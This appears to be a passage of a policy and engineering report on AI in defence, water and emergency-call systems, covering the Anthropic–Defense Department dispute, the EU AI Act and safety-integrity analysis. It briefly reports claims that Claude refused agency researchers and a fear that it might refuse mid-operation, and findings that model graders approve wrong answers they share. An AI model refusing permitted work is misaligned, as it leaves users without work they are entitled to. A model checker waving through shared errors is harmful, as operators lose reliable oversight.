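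The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, uses fixed copies of Claude that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Department and outside cloud companies test each new model before it goes into operational use.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

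Such a powerful customer can also try to remove the supplier's restrictions. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Department worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's special usage policy for defence work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets on their own.

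That autumn the Department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The California court later pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic as both a danger and essential to national security.

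Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even outside military work. The formal designation followed on 3 March under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

The government mainly argued that elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide how the military operates within the law. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over operations. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had wanted the Department to call the company in real time to request an exception. That could lead to deaths if a commander had only minutes to act. The Department also feared that Claude might refuse a task in the middle of an operation.

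According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Department spokesman Sean Parnell said the Department had no interest in the two uses Anthropic prohibited, mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the dispute was about who sets the limits, not about any planned use, and it is hard to see how the two restrictions would have hindered the Department in practice.

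Anthropic based its case on what it knew about its model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, the company argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the Department and offered to help it move to another supplier. Much as with the developer and the water utility, Anthropic understood the model's weaknesses and the Department understood the operations.

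Anthropic's restrictions existed only in the contract. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see the Department's prompts, so it would have learned of a violation only if someone told it.

### Two courts, two results

On 27 August, the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had denied it a fair process. The law in that case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and the court saw no evidence of that. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could access deployed models through a back door. The court also noted that on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had written "I think we are very close here" to Amodei about a new contract.

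On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The act covers risks from "any person". The majority held that it does not require hostile intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). It was enough that Claude might fail to do what the military needed. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the act required malicious intent too.

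The majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. The California court gave a different account of what appear to be the same events. It said the refusals came from an ordinary commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and that Anthropic worked promptly to resolve the problem. It also said that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but that Amodei then confirmed the company had no objection.

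The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The D.C. Circuit's majority found that the exclusion resulted from Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term and had no connection to its public statements, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). This finding is the more worrying one for other developers because it means a supplier can be excluded just for keeping a restriction. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* similarly warns that the government could use the law against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

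The designation under the second law remains in force, while the California court's injunction still blocks the other designation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

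So far, Anthropic has kept its two limits, but the Department chose to remove Claude rather than accept them. The California court accepted that the Department may choose its own AI supplier, and objected only to the broader penalties. The dispute also affects companies that broke no rule. Contractors that rely on Anthropic's models face legal risk and disruption, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). An integrator that had built Claude into a military product might have to replace the model and test the whole product again.

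### OpenAI's principles for national security work

OpenAI's principles for its national security partnerships exclude mass domestic surveillance and the use of force without appropriate human judgement, but both exclusions appear narrower than Anthropic's two prohibitions. The surveillance ban covers "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring, so it might allow a programme that the law authorises and limits. This would not satisfy Anthropic, which considers the law itself out of date.

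For weapons, informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and other limits on a system's use can satisfy OpenAI's requirement for judgement. A weapon that picked individual targets within those limits might therefore meet the requirement, although OpenAI promises to scrutinise targeting systems more closely. Anthropic would presumably not allow such a weapon, because it prohibits lethal autonomous warfare.

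OpenAI defends its approach on democratic grounds, writing that accountable institutions, not "a small group of private actors", should decide how governments use AI. The Defense Department's argument against Anthropic is similar. A critic could answer that a company that sells a model still has a duty to refuse uses for which it knows the model is too unreliable. OpenAI partly accepts this, since it requires a system to be reliable enough for its purpose.

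OpenAI explains how to oversee the limits more specifically than Anthropic's defence contract did. It says it should not deploy powerful systems where no appropriate body can meaningfully oversee them. Besides contract terms, it mentions rules for the model's behaviour, audit logs and software that detects misuse. These measures could reveal a violation that a contract alone would not. But OpenAI requires the extra technical measures only "where the risk warrants", and it accepts that it may have a limited view of sensitive operations.

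The principles bind a government only if OpenAI writes them into a contract with it. OpenAI plans to build "case law" from its decisions about particular uses. It promises to share these precedents within the company but not to publish them, so outsiders may never learn which uses it has refused.

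## What law and regulators require

Unlike developers' policies and contracts, a law can bind companies that never agreed to its conditions. The most detailed law for the uses discussed here is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for these uses don't apply until 2 December 2027, and a proposed official interpretation might exclude the hypothetical water agent from them.

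### The AI Act's high-risk category

The Act bans a few practices and attaches duties to AI systems that it classifies as "high-risk". A system can enter this category as part of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device. It can also enter through Annex III, a closed list of uses, on which two entries matter most for safety-critical uses:

- Point 2 covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
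- Point 5(d) covers systems that evaluate or classify emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, or set the order of dispatch. It also covers emergency patient triage.

The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have settled a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the US Defense Department.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), dated 19 May, give examples for both entries. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority, but national authorities will probably follow them, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*. The Commission took comments until 23 July and planned to adopt the final version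 by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog post. The guidelines were still a draft on 12 November, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), so the details below could change.

### What counts as a safety component

Under the Act, a component is a safety component if it performs a safety function, or if its failure would endanger people's health and safety or property. The Commission applies both criteria to regulated products. For example, it says AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently is a safety component if its failure could cause an explosion or carbon monoxide poisoning, even though saving gas isn't a safety function.

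The Commission applies a stricter test to infrastructure. A system counts only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for example by detecting dangerous conditions, triggering a safe stop or supervising another safety system. Systems that only inform staff or optimise cost and performance don't count. An AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network therefore counts, but a system that predicts when a gas pipeline will need maintenance doesn't, because it doesn't control safety functions and the pipeline's existing safety systems work independently of it.

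The invented water agent could be classified either way. A wrong chlorine dose can make people ill, so the agent resembles the gas appliance. But chlorine protects the people who drink the water rather than the pipes, and the integrator could argue that its agent only optimises the plant. The Commission's examples weaken that argument because they include a system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water, which also protects drinkers more than pipes. Recital 55 of the Act, which explains point 2, also treats protecting people's health and safety as an alternative to protecting the infrastructure. A court could reasonably prefer this wider reading, since the rule is meant to prevent harm to people.

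The Commission would also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. This makes some sense, because a dose limit in the controller makes a bad command from the agent less dangerous. But if the limit takes the agent out of the high-risk category, the Act's duties to test and document the agent no longer apply, and its classification depends entirely on a limit that nobody has to inspect under the Act. In the earlier example of a failure, the controller limited only high doses. An integrator that knew only that "the controller limits the dose" might have classified that agent as safe.

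For a system to count under point 2, the Commission would also require the organisation using it to be a "critical entity", meaning one that a member state has formally designated under a separate EU directive on resilience. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), which calls the conditions a "narrow gateway", points out that the same product would be high-risk under point 2 at a designated utility but not at an undesignated one. If the invented utility's government had not designated it, its system would fall outside point 2 regardless of what the chlorine protects.

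Critical entities also don't have to tell suppliers that a government has designated them, so an integrator might not know whether a customer's designation makes its product high-risk. The Commission says that suppliers can choose to meet the high-risk requirements anyway, and that a designated utility can demand compliance in its purchasing documents without explaining why. This works for a large utility with a procurement department, but a small one may not know that it has to ask for compliance.

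The electricity examples are hard to reconcile. The *Critical Infrastructure* page of the Commission's AI Act Service Desk lists a system that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions, such as load distribution or shutdown, but as not high-risk when it detects anomalies for an operator to check. In both cases, the software finds something unusual and a person decides what to do. The grid operator who asks a model which circuits to disconnect seems closer to the high-risk example, but a supplier could cite the other one.

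The AI Act Service Desk also excludes a system that warns a control centre of coming outages, partly because a false warning doesn't cause an outage. But the system might also fail to warn of a real outage, which would matter if operators had come to rely on it. In its chapter on regulated products, the Commission itself counts such missed detections as failures.

### Emergency calls

Point 5(d) is much broader. It applies whether or not a member state has designated the dispatch centre, and it covers fire and police calls as well as medical ones. The developers' policies may treat these types of call differently.

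A high-risk system remains high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. The Commission gives the example of software that listens to queued calls and alerts the call-taker to life-threatening ones. The call-taker decides whether to act, but the software is still high-risk because it classifies calls. The Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, and that human oversight is itself a requirement for high-risk systems. Anthropic's rules for physical equipment, by contrast, don't apply when a person approves each command.

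The provider of a system on the Annex III list can claim an exemption under Article 6(3) if the system does one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make

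The Commission reads these exemptions narrowly. It doesn't count scoring or ranking cases as a procedural task, or recommending a decision on a particular case as preparation. Software that ranks ambulance calls by urgency is therefore very unlikely to qualify. A tool that interprets wildfire risk in advance to help a commander decide where to station firefighters could qualify as preparation. A provider also can't avoid the high-risk rules by splitting its product into small agents that each do one harmless task, because the Commission treats agents that work together toward a high-risk purpose as a single system.

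Providers that use the exemption must document their reasoning and still register the system in an EU database, according to Inside Global Tech's *The European Commission opens public consultation on high-risk AI systems* (2025). The article describes the Act as it stood before its 2026 amendment.

Transcription software falls outside point 5(d) without needing an exemption because it doesn't assess how urgent a call is, although it may pick out keywords. This distinction is reasonable in law but less reliable in practice, because some transcription errors are hard to spot. A dispatcher will probably notice if the software writes "chess pain" for "chest pain", but may miss an omitted "not" because the transcript can still look normal.

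### When a general-purpose model becomes part of a high-risk system

The Act places most duties on the "provider", the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The provider of the water product is the integrator, even though another company trained the model inside it. Whether the system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the provider defines in its instructions, technical documents, advertising and sales material.

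General-purpose systems are difficult to classify this way because their providers present them as suitable for almost anything. In the Commission's view, a system presented as broadly applicable also has high-risk purposes unless the provider consistently limits its use or excludes those purposes, especially when the high-risk use is feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A ban in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote high-risk uses. For example, a provider whose terms forbid using the system to control waterworks could not rely on that ban if its website presented a waterworks as a success story.

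OpenAI and Anthropic permit some of these uses under certain conditions, so on the Commission's reading their general-purpose products could themselves count as high-risk systems. The developers have a partial defence, because the Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which combines a model with other components such as a user interface. A company that only sells access to a model can argue that the integrator creates the system. This argument is weaker for a finished chatbot or agent that a utility can use directly.

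Article 25 of the Act moves the provider's duties to another company, which may be an integrator or a deploying organisation, in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract can allocate the duties differently in this case.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

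A deploying organisation could easily meet the last condition by accident. For example, a dispatch centre might buy a general office assistant whose supplier has clearly excluded emergency uses. If a technician at the centre then connects it to the telephone system and instructs it to rank incoming calls, the centre becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on duties designed mainly for software companies. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may explain how much of a change is needed to make a deployer a provider.

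The company that supplied the original system must then cooperate with the new provider and give it the necessary information. The Act waives this duty if the supplier clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A ban in the terms of service can therefore discourage the use, but it can also leave a customer who ignores it without the documents needed to make the system safe. The supplier has a fair reason to refuse, since it never agreed to the use, but its refusal doesn't help the callers.

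### Duties of providers and deployers

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must assess its risks and test it against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. The provider must control the quality of any training data, keep technical documentation, write instructions for use and make the system record its activity. The design must allow people to oversee the system and intervene or stop it. The system must be suitably accurate, robust and secure against attack. After the sale, the provider must keep monitoring the system and report serious incidents.

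The Act doesn't set the thresholds, so the integrator could decide that its agent passes if it chooses an unsafe chlorine dose in fewer than one in 10,000 simulated changes. At 100 changes a day, that would permit about one unsafe setting every 100 days. An authority could object, but it would have to find out about the threshold and then argue that it is too lenient.

Deployers have fewer duties, mostly under Article 26. The utility would have to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't require these people to approve every change, so it is closer to Anthropic's rules for equipment than to OpenAI's policy. A public dispatch centre must also assess the system's effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it, but infrastructure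 systems under point 2 are exempt.

Article 43 of the EU AI Act lets the provider of an infrastructure or emergency-call system assess its own compliance, without an outside body examining the system first. The provider checks its documents and quality procedures against the Act, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU rules. The Act does involve outside assessors for some biometric systems and certain regulated products. Triage software may therefore need an independent assessment if it legally counts as a medical device, while software that ranks ambulance calls and isn't a medical device doesn't.

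Self-assessment is practical because few outside assessors understand both language models and waterworks, and an integrator can test a new version in its own simulator without waiting months for an appointment. But the integrator also has a financial interest in passing the product, since it earns nothing until then. National market surveillance authorities supervise the providers' assessments and can intervene, so the system isn't purely voluntary. In Germany, the Federal Network Agency is mainly responsible for this supervision, according to Legal 500.

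### The delay until December 2027

The high-risk rules were due to apply to the uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) still gave the same dates on 3 December 2026.

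Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies to write the standards by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). A company that follows an official standard is presumed to meet the matching part of the Act. Without standards, an integrator would have to work out for itself how accurate or robust its agent must be.

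The first standard, which appeared in October 2026, gives this presumption for the Act's requirements on quality management systems, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). Quality management concerns how a company organises its work, for example who approves a change or keeps the records. The other standards were still in development that month, but the duties will apply from the new deadline in December 2027 even if some standards are missing.

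Until then, the rules already in force do little for the water utility. Developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Since August 2026, the rules have also required that people be told when they are interacting with an AI system. This would help someone who calls emergency services and reaches an AI, but probably not someone who reaches a dispatcher while software ranks the call in the background. Neither rule requires anyone to test a pump-control agent before connecting it to the pumps.

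The Act's high-risk duties will apply to systems that enter use before 2 December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private water company that installs an agent in November 2027 could therefore keep running it without meeting the duties. If a neighbouring company buys the same type of agent a month later, its supplier might have to meet them. Legal 500 notes that lawmakers meant design changes to be judged by type and model, so the later copy might be exempt too.

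It is unclear how this exemption will apply to a product built on a remote model. If the developer replaces the model in 2028, the pumps and the integrator's software stay the same, but the part that chooses the chlorine dose is new. This looks like a significant change to the design. If regulators treat it as one, a developer's routine update could suddenly make the integrator responsible for full compliance. Otherwise, an exempt product could eventually contain a model that nobody has assessed under the Act.

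### US federal agencies

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, defines "high-impact" AI as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on matters such as safety, civil rights or critical infrastructure. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if an agency uses it for safety-critical functions of infrastructure such as dams, electrical grids and emergency services. An agency can overturn the presumption if it finds a particular use doesn't fit the definition.

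OMB told agencies to test high-impact AI before deployment and to prepare for the risks they find. If an agency can't inspect a supplier's model, it can query the service and examine the outputs. Agencies must also write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, expected benefits, data and risks. After deployment, they must monitor the system, train the operators and maintain human oversight with suitable fail-safes. OMB gave agencies a year, until April 2026, to introduce these practices, and told them to stop using any high-impact AI that didn't comply.

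An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, but only after finding that meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report waivers to OMB and review them every year. Waivers could be useful in an emergency, when a long test might delay help. But the officer who grants a waiver works for the agency that wants to use the system, and "critical operations" describes much of what a dam operator or emergency agency does.

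The memorandum would cover an agent that controlled a federal dam but not one at the invented town utility, because OMB's rules bind federal agencies and not the companies and local governments that supply most drinking water. An integrator that sells to both the federal agency and the utility might still sell them the same tested product, but the utility would have no right to demand the agency's test results.

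### State laws and sector regulators

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 covers private infrastructure. An organisation that uses a critical AI system to control all or part of a critical infrastructure facility must write a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as NIST's AI risk management framework. The organisation must develop the policy after deploying the system, which is odd because an operator can address risks most easily before the equipment depends on the AI. The act doesn't require a test or a regulator's approval of the policy.

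In 2024, California ordered its Office of Emergency Services to analyse the risks that generative AI poses to the state's critical infrastructure, including risks of mass casualties. The analysis could lead to rules later, but it doesn't restrict which AI systems a utility may connect to its pumps.

Industry regulators base their rules on the equipment and the people who run it. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, requires grid operators to staff their control rooms with certified people. A certified person therefore remains responsible for the switching when a model suggests which circuits to disconnect. Someone can understand the grid well enough to be certified and still fail to recognise a plausible but wrong answer from a language model.

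In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada jointly published principles for developing AI systems for nuclear use. They advised companies to consider how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the system has. The paper is not binding, but nuclear operators already work under strict licences that would require them to justify any AI that affected a safety system.

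### Does existing safety law already cover these uses?

Some critics of AI-specific rules argue that the law should regulate the danger and leave the choice of technology to the operator. Drinking water rules show the appeal of this approach. US federal rules have long prohibited utilities that treat surface water from letting the disinfectant in water entering the pipes fall below 0.2 milligrams per litre for more than four hours. The agent in the earlier example, which kept the chlorine too low all night, could have caused a violation. The rule applies whether the fault lies with an agent, a tired operator or a broken pump. A second set of rules for the agent would add paperwork, and the utility might spend money on it that could have gone towards a better alarm.

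The European Commission's *AI Act* page, by contrast, says that existing laws provide some protection but are insufficient for the problems particular to AI, partly because it is often impossible to find out why a system made a decision. Its examples are hiring and public benefits, where a person may never learn that a decision was unfair. The argument is weaker for waterworks, because an instrument can measure the chlorine in the water even if nobody knows why the system chose that dose.

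A stronger reply is that water law binds the utility but doesn't normally require the integrator to test its agent or the developer to announce a new version. A limit on the chlorine level also reveals a failure only once the dose is wrong. Emergency calls may have no comparable measurement, because it's hard to tell whether a patient would have survived if the ambulance had come sooner.

Sector law therefore works well for setting the result a plant must achieve, and repeating that requirement in AI law would be wasteful. AI law is more useful for placing duties on the companies that build the software. The EU's AI Act places duties on the integrator, but under the Commission's draft it may do so at only some waterworks.

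| Rule | Who is bound | Are tests required? | Who checks | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses in Annex III | Providers and deployers | Yes, by the provider | The provider itself, under the supervision of national authorities | From 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers | Only for the most capable models | The Commission | Since 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 |
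| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | US federal agencies | Yes, before deployment, unless waived | The agency itself, which reports waivers to OMB | Issued April 2025; practices due April 2026 |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Organisations that use AI to control critical infrastructure | No; a risk management policy | No regulator has to approve the policy | 2025 |
| North American grid reliability standards | Grid operators | Certification of operators, not tests of AI | The reliability corporation and its regional bodies | Already in force |
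| Joint nuclear principles | Nobody; the principles are advice | No | Nobody, though nuclear licences still apply | Published September 2024 |

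## Engineering analysis: independent limits, redundancy and fallback

Safety engineers assume that every component will sometimes fail. They estimate how often it will fail dangerously, then add equipment and procedures that stop the failure from hurting anyone. This method gives a fairly clear answer for the hypothetical water agent, but it works much less well for emergency calls.

### Functional safety and integrity levels

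Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on its protective systems working correctly. The main standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote for electrical, electronic and programmable systems in any industry. Engineers who follow it distinguish the control system, which runs the equipment in normal operation, from the safety systems, which act when something goes wrong. A safety system needs a sensor to detect the danger, logic to choose a response, and a device such as a valve or switch to carry it out. It brings the equipment to a safe state or keeps it there, as the utility's high-level switch does.

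The agent is part of the control system, and it can make mistakes without endangering the town as long as something else reliably catches the dangerous ones. Rausand writes in *Reliability of Safety Systems* that each layer of protection should deal with a specific hazard, work independently of the other layers, be dependable and allow regular checks. Two layers are independent only if engineers can show that no single cause could disable both. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several safeguards at once.

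The usual measure of a safety system is its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it won't work when the plant needs it. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and SIL 4 is the strictest. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) explains that a system is in "low demand" mode if the plant needs it no more than once a year. The level of such a system depends on its probability of failure on demand. If the plant needs the system more often, or all the time, the level depends on dangerous failures per hour, which the table converts into years.

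| Level | Low demand: how often the system may fail | Higher demand: time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 demands | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 demands | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 demands | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 demands | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

Suppose the water agent chooses an unsafe setting once in 100,000 actions. At 100 actions a day, that would happen about once every 2.7 years. If the utility relied on the agent alone to keep the water safe, this would be about four times the maximum rate allowed even for SIL 1. A lower rate alone would not be enough, because the standard also sets requirements for a system's design and redundancy.

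### A dose limit at the water utility

The utility can do much better by adding a limit that works independently of the model, which Anthropic's policy also requires in some form. Suppose a separate controller rejects any setting outside a safe range, and that it fails once in 100 demands. An unsafe setting then reaches the water only if the agent chooses it and the limit fails:

0.365 unsafe settings a year × 0.01 = 0.00365 a year, or about once in 274 years

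Engineers often do this calculation in reverse. They decide how often an accident would be tolerable and divide that rate by how often the safety system has to act, as Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* describes. If the town would accept one such accident in 1,000 years, the limit could fail in at most 0.27 percent of demands, which would require SIL 2.

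The result assumes, among other things, that the limit covers every unsafe setting. In the earlier example of a failure, the controller had a maximum dose but no minimum, so it would have let every dangerously low dose through. A programming mistake has the same effect. If a technician enters a maximum of 40 milligrams per litre instead of 4, the limit fails every time the agent requests 20, rather than once in 100 demands. Rausand calls such faults systematic failures, and only a change to the design or procedures removes them.

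The utility must also test the limit. Suppose the limit breaks unnoticed once in 50 years on average, and technicians test it every year. Each fault then lasts about six months before a test reveals it, so the limit is out of action 1 percent of the time. A figure of one failure in 100 demands could come from this calculation. If technicians tested the limit only every four years, it would be out of action about 4 percent of the time, and the expected interval between accidents would fall from 274 years to 68.

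The calculation also assumes low demand, meaning that the agent rarely chooses an unsafe setting. An agent that chose one once in 1,000 actions would do so every ten days, and a broken limit would almost certainly let one through before the next annual test. The town would then have an accident about as often as the limit broke, once in 50 years, and yearly testing would hardly help. The utility can watch for this by checking the record of rejected settings. If the limit rejects three in a month, the agent is choosing unsafe settings much more often than once in 100,000 actions.

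Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy. The agent and the limit might both rely on the same chlorine sensor. If that sensor reads too low, the agent raises the dose, and a limit that checks the same reading won't trigger. If one in ten unsafe settings has this cause, the limit fails in about 11 percent of cases, and the expected interval drops to 25 years. A second sensor would probably improve safety more than a better model would. The limit also isn't independent if the agent can log in to the controller and change the limit.

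Some limits are physical and need no software. CISA's *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility* (2021) reports that in February 2021 intruders used the control software of a US drinking water plant to raise the dose of sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical. Staff noticed and corrected the dose before the software raised an alarm. The advisory recommends physical limits such as a small chemical pump or reservoir, gearing on valves, and pressure switches. If the pump is small enough, neither an intruder nor a mistaken AI agent can make the water dangerously alkaline. These measures suit small utilities because they require little knowledge of cyber security.

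A small pump limits how much chemical enters the water per hour, but the concentration still doubles if the water flow halves and the pump keeps running at the same speed. A small pump also can't prevent too low a dose. For that, the utility needs an active safeguard, such as a separate chlorine sensor that starts a backup pump.

### Why a second model may add little

Another option is to have a second model check the first, but both may misread the same ambiguous instruction or have learned the same mistake from similar training data. Suppose each chooses a wrong setting, usually a harmless one, once in 1,000 actions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong only once in a million actions. Shared causes of error would make this more frequent.

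Let *p* be the chance that one model errs, and *b* the share of its errors that the other model has in common with it. The chance that both err is then about

*bp* + ((1 − *b*)*p*)²

The first term covers errors common to both models, and the second covers separate errors that happen to coincide. With *p* = 0.001 and *b* = 0.1, the result is 0.0001008, or about one in 10,000. The second model reduces errors tenfold instead of a thousandfold. The common errors account for nearly all the remaining risk, even though they make up only a tenth of each model's errors.

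| Share of errors in common (*b*) | Chance that both models err | Expected interval at 100 actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 27 years |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 | 2.5 years |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 | 99 days |
| 0.5 | 1 in 2,000 | 20 days |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 days |

Nobody appears to have measured *b* for pump or chlorine settings. Part 6 of IEC 61508 (IEC, 2010) gives a method for estimating common-cause failures, but it is for hardware. The best evidence about language models comes from other tasks.

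*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. A system that checks for errors by comparing two models' outputs will miss these shared mistakes. The 60 percent figure isn't a measurement of *b*, because it leaves out the questions that only one model got wrong.

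The same study found that the errors of more accurate models were more alike, even when the models came from different companies. A utility that bought the two best models could therefore get less diversity than it expected. Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answer. A model that checks the water agent's settings could likewise approve a wrong setting because it would have chosen the same one.

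*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while the study cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. GPT-4o is now an old model, but Kim and colleagues' finding about accuracy gives little reason to expect newer models' errors to be less correlated.

Software engineers were studying whether separately written programs fail independently long before language models existed. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same program, which decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The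 48 programs that passed an initial screening were run on a million test cases. At least two programs failed together on 429 of them, compared with about 115 that would be expected if the programs failed independently.

Many of the faulty programs shared one mistake in geometry. The task was to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but the programs calculated the circle through all three points, and a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. The mistake appeared in programs by different agents and in all three programming languages, so changing the supplier or the language did not remove it.

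Redundancy still helped when Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and let the majority decide. The average number of failures fell from 387 per million cases for a single program to 131 for a group. If the programs had failed independently, the average for a group would have been less than one per million. Much of the gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which was responsible for more than half of all the failures.

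Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) found larger benefits in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*. They paired programs for three mathematical tasks and counted a pair as failing only if both programs were wrong. On one task, for programs that failed about once in 100,000 cases, pairs of AI-written programs failed 119 times less often than single ones, which corresponds to a *b* of just under 1 percent. Pairing a human-written program with an AI-written one gave a 407-fold improvement, probably because people and models tend to make different mistakes. The results varied widely between tasks, and the researchers warn that estimates for the most reliable programs should be treated with caution.

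Both experiments tested finished programs, which engineers can examine before use, not models making live decisions. Under Almeida and colleagues' measure, a pair also succeeds whenever one program is right, but a waterworks has no list of correct answers to show which model is right. If one model proposes 1 milligram of chlorine per litre and the other proposes 3, the controller needs a rule, such as keeping the current dose and calling an operator.

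A second model is worth considering for errors that no simple limit can catch, such as a permitted but wasteful pump schedule. It is a poor substitute for a dose limit, which is cheaper, easier to test and unlikely to make the same errors as the first model. Two models may also depend on the same internet connection or cloud company, so one outage could disable both.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

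CISA and its partners apply much of this thinking in their guidance on AI in operational technology. They use "safety" to mean functional safety throughout, so their warning that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" most clearly rules out using a model as the dose limit or the high-level switch. The water agent is part of the control system, but it goes against the agencies' separate advice to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop.

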